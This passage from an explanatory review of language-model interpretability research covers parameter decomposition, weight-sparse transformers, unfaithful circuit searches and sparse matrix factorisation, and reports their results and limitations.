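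The earlier ReLU neuron has a bias of −1 and two inputs of 0.6. An attribution graph gives each input an influence of 0.6. If one input fell to 0.3, a reader relying on that graph would expect the output to fall by 0.3, from 0.2 to −0.1. A computational graph would include the rule ReLU(a + b − 1), which gives the correct answer of 0.

Bushnaq and colleagues say their explanations are incomplete because the pronoun graph is an attribution graph. To get a computational graph, they would need to describe how pieces interact inside each MLP neuron and each softmax. Their early tests on MLP neurons suggest that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, but they consider the evidence far from conclusive.

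### Where the decomposition breaks down

The pieces are only partly robust to adversarial removal. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversary more and more optimisation steps and measured the KL divergence between the altered and original models' predictions:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can therefore completely change the model's predictions.

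Robustness matters because the researchers want to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model. If two texts need different sets of pieces, a model with both sets should still handle both texts. Without robustness, adding the second set could spoil the first explanation. But demanding complete robustness could rule out good decompositions, because the adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from many unused pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals people would realistically make, but they don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough.

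They also have no general measure of simplicity. They rely on low rank and infrequent use as proxies, but a short description of the weights in use isn't necessarily a short description of what those weights compute.

The method also relies on the model needing different functions at different times. According to a comment under *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), several circuits in one layer would be hard for the method to separate if the model used all of them on every token. Such functions do exist, since the model needs the previous-token pieces on nearly every token.

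In the same post, the researchers describe the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but 67 million parameters is small even next to GPT-2 small's 124 million. In an outside test reported in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the adversarial method to single matrices in GPT-2 small and Qwen models. The method did not reproduce the original models well enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they used a modified version. However, they were testing it against their own method and may not have found its best settings.

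### Training with sparse weights

Another option is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (individual entries of the residual stream), which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many channels.

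The circuits are also much finer-grained than graphs of heads and MLP blocks. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads or writes one residual channel, and an edge is one nonzero weight. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the fewest nodes that could do the task with all other nodes fixed at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same training loss.

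One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

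This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that someone could understand such a circuit without starting from a particular task.

A second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

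#### The cost in capability

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, however, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed both size and the computation required as obstacles.

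Making activations sparse may take fewer resources than making weights sparse. The five-layer model in *Sparse Transformer*, trained on short children's stories, allows only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active on a token. A language model wrote descriptions of neurons and used them to predict which texts would activate each one. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of the 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the correct word's probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight while keeping the same loss required MLP blocks only about 2.3 times as wide. But the model is very small, and its attention heads are ordinary.

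#### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories. Circuits were usually smaller in the sparse models, as Gao and colleagues had found, but the search could also find circuits for things the model didn't do. In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that completed sentences about a man with "is" and sentences about a woman with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10.

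Drori also studied sentences with two names, where the model had to predict a pronoun for the first person. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by detecting the gender of the second name and choosing the opposite one. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it could not have been relying on that method.

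These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, predicting "he" or "she" took around 100 nodes. In a comment on the post, a researcher who helped develop parameter decomposition reported the same problem in their own graphs and recommended the same remedy, removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of nodes instead of all of them.

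Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuit searches by examining one weight at a time. They removed an MLP weight, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's. For dense models, the figures were 1.5% (Drori's) and 0.4% (Pythia-70m). Sparse training helped, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable rule, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

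#### Carrying the results over to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks called bridges that translated between their activations before every attention and MLP block. They changed the channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, then translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and changing one channel successfully doesn't show that the rest of their circuits match.

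Models trained separately may not match at all. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a model with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in short logical proofs. When they compared groups of connections between components, the two versions' circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than random selections would. The overlap between attention heads looked high, but fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random. As with the copying circuits, different connections could perform the same computation, so the low overlap doesn't prove that the models used different algorithms.

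Yan and colleagues get sparse connections from ordinary models, without training new ones, by approximating a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one piece that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Unlike parameter decomposition, the method doesn't require that the model need only a few pieces on each input.

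Yan and colleagues tested their method on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. Its circuits needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to reach the same accuracy. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, which gave a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but used about 140 times as much text. However, both models kept about a third as many nonzero weights as the original matrices, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models, where one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Yan and colleagues also found that some pieces interacted through the MLP nonlinearity, and warned against assuming that each piece is independent or has only one meaning.
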